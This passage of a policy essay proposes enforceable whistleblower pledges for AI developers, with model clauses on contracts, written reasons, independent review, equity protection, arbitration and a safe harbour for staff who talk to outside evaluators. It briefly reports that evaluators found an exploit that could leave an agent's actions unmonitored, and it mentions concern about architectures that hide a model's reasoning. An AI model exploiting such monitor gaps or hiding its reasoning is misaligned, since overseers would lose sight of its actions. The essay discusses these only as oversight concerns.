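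A company that upholds no complaints may have well-behaved managers or a biased investigator. A low number of reports isn't necessarily a good sign either. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed American firms, which found that firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Staff at those firms probably trusted the system enough to use it.

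The more informative figures concern what happened to the reporters, because they do not depend on anyone complaining or on the company agreeing. An analyst who was already comparing the ratings of named reporters with those of similar colleagues could add retention and promotion, matching people by level, team, length of service and previous rating and checking both groups a year later. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for 100 people in each group:

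| One year later | Reporters | Matched colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the company | 78 | 88 |
| Dismissed or laid off | 9 | 4 |
| Resigned | 13 | 8 |
| Lower rating, among those who stayed | 21 of 78 (27%) | 15 of 88 (17%) |
| Promoted, among those who stayed | 9 of 78 (12%) | 16 of 88 (18%) |

Reporters fare worse in every row, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could produce a retention gap of about ten points in either direction, as large as the gap here. If the same pattern held for three years, with 300 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of only about six points, so it would be unlikely to explain the difference.

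Bias is harder to remove from the comparison than random variation. People who object to a launch may already be unhappy at the company, so some would have left anyway. That is one reason to list resignations separately from dismissals, although some people resign because a manager has made their job miserable. The comparison also leaves out anonymous reporters, who may have the most reason to fear retaliation. Because it gives an average, a gap of zero would not show that the company treated a particular researcher fairly.

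Companies can object that publishing small numbers might identify people. If only four employees raised concerns, reporting that one of them lost her job would expose her. To avoid this, companies could pool several years of data, or let an outside assessor hold the records and publish only the comparison. Their lawyers will certainly raise a more awkward objection, that a bad result would help anyone suing the company. But without the comparison, a company cannot know whether its managers are keeping its promise.

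No major AI developer publishes such figures, according to AIWI, although companies elsewhere publish some of the simpler ones. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish reports on the warnings the office receives. These will help a little, but they need not cover what later happened to the people who sent the warnings.

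Some AI developers may resist even publishing their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that when AIWI asked developers to do so, one of them, which it did not name, sent a cease-and-desist letter.

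## Writing a pledge that can be enforced

A developer could fix most of the weaknesses in its pledge with a few pages of ordinary contract terms. Companies do revise their pledges after criticism. AIWI made thirteen recommendations on OpenAI's 2024 policy and found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it called critical, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. AIWI still sees gaps, including some whose fixes would demand the most of the company, such as making the promise legally binding and letting staff appeal.

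The model clauses below are for a California employer, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the company's share plan and tax position. The share figures are for the hypothetical researcher with a $4 million grant whom the company dismisses after 18 months.

### Making the promise part of the contract

An employee who relies on a policy has to get past her at-will offer letter. The company can remove that obstacle by saying outright that the promise is contractual, in a document that a senior officer signs, because many offer letters recognise no other kind of change:

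> This section is part of your employment contract. The company may end your employment at will, but not because of activity that this section protects. If your offer letter, the staff handbook or a share plan conflicts with this section, this section applies. The company may narrow this section only on 90 days' written notice, and never for a report you have already made.

The company could still reorganise, or dismiss an employee for poor work or for no reason. But it could no longer end her contract claim early by pointing to the offer letter, so it would have to defend or settle more cases. It should also put the same term in its agreements with staffing agencies, since its own promise does not stop them from dropping a contractor who complained.

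American union contracts usually go further and require just cause for any dismissal. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their standard contracts before, when both dropped non-disparagement terms in 2024.

### Decisions made after a report

#### Written reasons

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they never had its reasons in writing, and the company later referred to a further breach of trust. A clause on reasons would have made it commit itself at the start:

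> For 12 months after you raise a concern, the company will give you written reasons before it dismisses or demotes you, lowers your rating, pay or equity award, or takes away your main project, your access or a large part of your computing resources. It will state the main facts and the rule or standard it relies on. In a later dispute, the company may add a reason only if it could not reasonably have known of that reason at the time.

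The last sentence is the most important because it stops a company from replacing a weak reason with a better one once a lawyer is involved. The exception allows for misconduct discovered later.

OpenAI's research leaders wrote, in a statement that Financial Express reproduced, that the company generally keeps "individual employment matters private". That is a good reason not to publish the details, but the company could still give them to the employee concerned. A leak inquiry is harder, because full reasons might reveal what the security team knows. In that case, the company could give the employee a summary and put the rest in a file for an independent reviewer.

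The clause would take up managers' time, and a badly worded letter could make the company lose a case it deserved to win. British employers already face some of this risk, since many dismissed employees there can demand written reasons.

#### Independent sign-off

OpenAI's process gives a manager a say in the outcome of a retaliation complaint. It would be better to have someone independent look at the decision before it takes effect:

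> During the same 12 months, none of these decisions takes effect until an independent reviewer approves it in writing. The reviewer must have had no part in the decision you questioned, and will consider whether the company would have done the same if you had raised no concern. The reviewer will answer within ten working days. Meanwhile, the company may suspend you on full pay, with continued vesting, if it reasonably believes you are an immediate security risk.

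A year normally includes an annual performance review, but the 90 days covered by the presumption in California law often do not. The reviewer should answer to a board committee of outside directors and not come from the legal department. AIWI repeats the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

If only reporters' files go to the reviewer, confidentiality is at risk, because a manager whose decision is held up will guess that his engineer has reported something. The company can avoid this by sending every decision of these kinds through the reviewer's office, which would hold the list of reporters and examine their files closely. An anonymous reporter would not be on the list. She could identify herself to the reviewer when a decision goes against her, but she would then be trusting one more person with her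 secret.

Suppose a company of 5,000 people has 200 named reporters a year and makes listed decisions affecting 50 of them. Close reviews of those 50 files, at ten hours each, would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Quick checks on 1,000 other files, at 15 minutes each, would add 250 hours.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, agreed to a check of this kind for its nuclear plants in 2009, in a settlement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over alleged retaliation. The TVA had to ask whether a proposed action was lawful and whether it might discourage other workers from raising concerns. An AI developer could adopt the second question. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three researchers, a reviewer who asked that question might have told the company to explain the dismissals better to the researchers' colleagues.

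#### A later check of ratings and pay

A reviewer who approves decisions one at a time will miss the promotion for which nobody nominated her. It takes a comparison to find that:

> After each of your next two annual reviews, the reviewer will compare your rating, pay, new equity and promotion with your earlier record and with those of similar colleagues, and will tell you what they conclude. If the company cannot explain a drop, the company will correct it and pay you the difference.

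In the earlier example of a rating that fell one level, the correction would cost $420,000, nearly all of it in shares. The check is also imprecise when applied to one person, particularly on a team of four where nobody else does similar work, so the reviewer would have to read the manager's reasons as well as compare numbers.

OpenAI's optional contact with some complainants after 30 to 45 days comes too early for this. Anthropic's commitment is more promising. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic undertook to verify compliance with its reporting policy through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure. It suggests counting reports and cases of retaliation, and asking people who report concerns how satisfied they were with the process. Anthropic had already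 informally given METR some figures on the use of its reporting system when METR reviewed its compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Protecting the shares

These terms belong in the share plan or the grant agreement as well as in the pledge, because plan administrators follow the plan's wording. Most plans cancel unvested awards on the day a job ends.

#### Vesting while a complaint is open

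> If you file a retaliation complaint within 60 days after your dismissal, your unvested awards do not lapse until the dispute ends. Shares that would have vested go into a holding account, and your time to exercise options stops running. If you lose, the shares in the account return to the company.

If the researcher's dispute took nine months, $750,000 of shares at the grant price would build up in the account. If the company won, it would lose little beyond some administration and the use of those shares to recruit her replacement. An employee with a hopeless claim would gain nothing by filing it. However, the researcher could not pay her rent from the account. She should at least be able to order a sale from it when other holders can sell, with the cash staying in the account, to protect her from a fall in the share price.

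#### Fixed eligibility for tender offers

A private company can also give up its power to exclude people from tender offers:

> If you own vested shares, you may sell in every sale the company arranges, on the same date, at the same price and up to the same limit as a current employee with the same holding. The company will not consider why you left, what you have said about the company or whether you have a claim against it. Time spent in a retaliation dispute counts towards any length-of-service requirement.

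OpenAI adopted much of this in June 2024, when it gave current and former staff the same limit, but it kept priority for current staff if a sale was oversubscribed. Without that priority, current staff would sell less in an oversubscribed sale. Suppose investors will buy $100 million of shares, current staff want to sell $90 million and former staff want to sell $30 million. With priority, current staff sell all $90 million and former staff sell $10 million. With equal treatment, everyone sells five sixths of what they offered, so current staff sell $75 million and former staff $25 million. Companies hold these sales largely to retain staff, and many would therefore refuse to drop the priority. They could still accept the rest of the clause.

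#### Restoring forfeited shares

> If the company retaliated, it will release the shares in the account to you, along with any others that would have vested within 24 months after your dismissal. It will not deduct anything you receive from a new employer.

At the grant price, the researcher would recover $2 million of the $2.5 million she forfeited. If the shares had risen by 64%, she would recover $3.28 million. The 24-month limit is a compromise that spares the two sides an expensive dispute over how long she would have stayed. The company should record how it chose the figure, because a California court can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

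Companies would object most to the final sentence, because the employee might receive two grants for the same months. But if the company could deduct her new grant, it would pay least for retaliating against the people competitors most want to hire, who include many of its best safety researchers.

Boards already know how to write such terms. Executives often have a clause under which their unvested shares vest early if a buyer dismisses them without cause soon after an acquisition.

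### Deciding the dispute

#### The burden of proof

Someone who relies only on a pledge would probably have to prove that her report was the reason for her dismissal. The company can adopt California's contributing-factor test, which already applies to reports of lawbreaking:

> You must show that your report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. The company will give the court or arbitrator the factual record of its investigation, including interview notes, no matter who conducted it.

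The company would lose some cases in which it probably would have dismissed the employee anyway. In return, its managers would have to learn only one standard.

The last sentence addresses a gap that AIWI found in OpenAI's policy, which doesn't promise that the company won't invoke attorney-client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. If lawyers run an investigation, the company may try to withhold what witnesses told them. Under the pledge, the company could still keep legal advice about the dispute itself private.

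#### An arbitrator chosen by both sides

Sayidali and colleagues praise the federal proposals for barring clauses that force staff into arbitration before any dispute exists. These proposals include Senator Grassley's bill, a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced in June 2026, and, to a lesser extent, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. A pledge can follow the same principle by letting the employee choose once the dispute has begun:

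> After a dispute begins, you may take it to court or to an arbitrator. An arbitration body will supply seven names, and you and the company will strike names in turn until one remains. The company will pay the arbitrator, who will publish the decision without trade secrets and, if you wish, without your name.

American employers and unions have long chosen arbitrators in this way. The method works less well for a single employee, because the company may appear before the same arbitrator again and she probably won't. Publishing decisions would let other staff and their lawyers see which arbitrators always find for the company.

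Arbitration can benefit the developer too. OpenAI said it did not think a public back-and-forth with the three researchers would be productive. It could show its evidence to an arbitrator in private, and if it won, outsiders would have a much better reason to believe it.

#### Legal fees

> The company will pay your reasonable legal fees as they arise, up to $150,000, and the rest if you win. You repay nothing if you lose, unless the court or arbitrator finds that you knew your complaint was false.

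With five disputes a year, the company would spend at most $750,000 a year on cases it won. Companies commonly advance legal fees to directors and executives who face claims over their work, so the arrangement would already be familiar. AIWI offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers, but an employee should not have to depend on a charity to enforce a promise made by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

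### A safe harbour for talking to evaluators

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who stays within its stated limits. Safety staff at AI companies need one for their conversations with outside evaluators, because some of them have these conversations as part of their jobs and can be fired for them. In their letter to OpenAI, quoted by Koch and his co-authors, the three researchers wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". OpenAI believed they had broken its rules. The clear rules the researchers asked for would help regardless of which side was right.

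#### Anthropic's rules and OpenAI's pilot

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their access is roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

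An Anthropic employee can learn from this whom she may talk to and what she must leave out. But permission to talk doesn't protect her if she misjudges the limits, and she would want both the permission and the protection in writing. The ban on discussing architecture is also a serious limitation. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic considers the subject too likely to leak. But the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about new architectures that might hide a model's reasoning, and an Anthropic employee with the same worry could not explain it fully to METR.

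The permission also does not extend to every evaluator. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, does narrower work and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI tried a more controlled arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Both had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed there, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found an exploit that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the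 summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

Under these rules, an employee can easily tell that a conversation is allowed, since it takes place in the building on company equipment. But she may be less frank if an escort is listening. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, thezvi reports. This is useful, but OpenAI could also work out from a request for confirmation which of a few employees had been talking.

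#### A model clause

OpenAI's research leaders wrote in October that the company would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". A safe harbour can make that a rule:

> You may discuss the safety of our models, tests and safeguards with staff of the evaluators on our published list, using company systems or a channel we have approved for them. You do not need permission for each conversation. You may not share customer data, legally privileged material or designs on the restricted list. You may tell an evaluator that a restricted design creates a risk, and ask us to let a cleared evaluator hear the details on our premises. We will not try to find out who told an evaluator something this section allows them to share. We will not punish you for an honest mistake about these limits if you report it within two working days of noticing it.

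The clause would have helped the three researchers to different degrees. Balesni would not have needed special authorisation to talk to Greenblatt if Redwood had been on the list. Korbak would have known in advance whether he could use Signal with METR's team, and could not have claimed an honest mistake if Signal was missing from the approved list. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, not an evaluator, but a similar rule about internal access could have protected her, since she says she reported her mistake at once.

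A company would have to maintain the list, approve a messaging app that keeps records and accept that evaluators will hear some embarrassing things. It should also promise to keep protecting people who spoke to an evaluator before it dropped that evaluator from the list. For questions that no listed evaluator can answer, the company could add Third Opinion, an AIWI service through which insiders can anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information.

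### The companies' objections

Developers reasonably worry that evaluators working inside their buildings could take proprietary information to rivals, because people in the field change jobs often. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. A restricted list deals with much of the problem, but a company could put nearly everything on it, so the pledge should require entries to be specific and approved by a board committee. It should also always leave some way for a cleared evaluator to hear about a danger. A secret may still occasionally get out, but the company has to accept some of that risk if it wants outsiders to believe its safety claims.

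Federal trade-secret law already protects someone who confidentially gives a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not cover disclosures to evaluators, so their access depends on the company's consent.

The companies are largely right about public leaks. Without limits, the promise to whistleblowers that House Democrats requested from OpenAI would protect someone who posted the monitoring exploit online before OpenAI had fixed it. A pledge doesn't need to cover giving confidential documents to a journalist while the internal channels, regulators and evaluators are all available. The case is harder when an employee has tried those channels and received no answer. A company could protect her for saying publicly that a serious risk exists, without technical details, if the board committee has not replied to her report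 within 60 days. Many companies would refuse even this, but a pledge without it would still be worth having as long as the other channels work.

Some people will make bad-faith reports to put off a dismissal. Several limits make this less attractive:

- The company need not protect a report if it can show that the employee knew it was false.
- A second report on the same subject does not start a new 12 months.
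- Criticism that the manager wrote before the report counts in his favour.
- The reviewer must answer within ten working days.

If the employee earns $400,000 and vests $1 million of shares a year, a two-week delay costs the company about $54,000. A few people will get that money without deserving it. For a company that pays so much for talent, that is a smaller problem than staff keeping quiet about a dangerous model.

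The worry that managers will be afraid to manage is harder to answer completely. The sign-off covers only the listed decisions, so a manager can still tell a reporter that her analysis is wrong or her code is late. If the reviewer approves a manager's decision, the approval is good evidence for him in any later dispute. But some managers will avoid giving a reporter a deserved low rating because they don't want to explain it to a stranger. Training managers and having them take notes promptly would help, but the company would probably have to accept some inflated ratings for a year.

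### One clause before and after

In its 2026 policy, OpenAI writes that retaliation "is not tolerated and may result in discipline, up to and including termination". This statement covers possible discipline for a manager who retaliates, but not what happens to the employee who was retaliated against.

With the choices above, the clause would read:

> We will not retaliate against you for raising a concern in good faith, helping someone else raise one, or talking to a listed evaluator within our rules. This promise is part of your contract and limits our right to dismiss you at will. For 12 months after you raise a concern, we will give you written reasons for any decision on the attached list, and an independent reviewer must approve the decision before it takes effect. The reviewer will also check your rating, pay and equity after each of your next two annual reviews. If you complain of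 retaliation, your unvested shares will not lapse while the dispute is open, and you may sell vested shares on the same terms as current staff. You may take the dispute to court or to an arbitrator we select together, and we will pay your legal fees up to the stated limit. If your report contributed to the decision you are challenging, we must prove by clear and convincing evidence that we would have made it anyway. If we retaliated, we will offer you your job back, pay your lost salary and bonus, and restore the shares that would have vested within 24 months. We will discipline whoever was responsible.

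The company eliminated the researcher's job three weeks after she reported that her team had skipped the persuasion test. No statute covered her concern, and under the old clause she would have had to argue that the policy was part of her contract. Under the new clause, the company has to explain in writing why it is eliminating her job, and the reviewer can ask when it planned the cut and whose other jobs it considered. If the reviewer approves the decision and she disputes it, her shares go into the holding account and the company pays her lawyer up to the limit. She still has to show that her email contributed to the decision. If executives had approved a budget that included the job cut a month before she wrote the email, the company would probably win, and the shares would go back to it.
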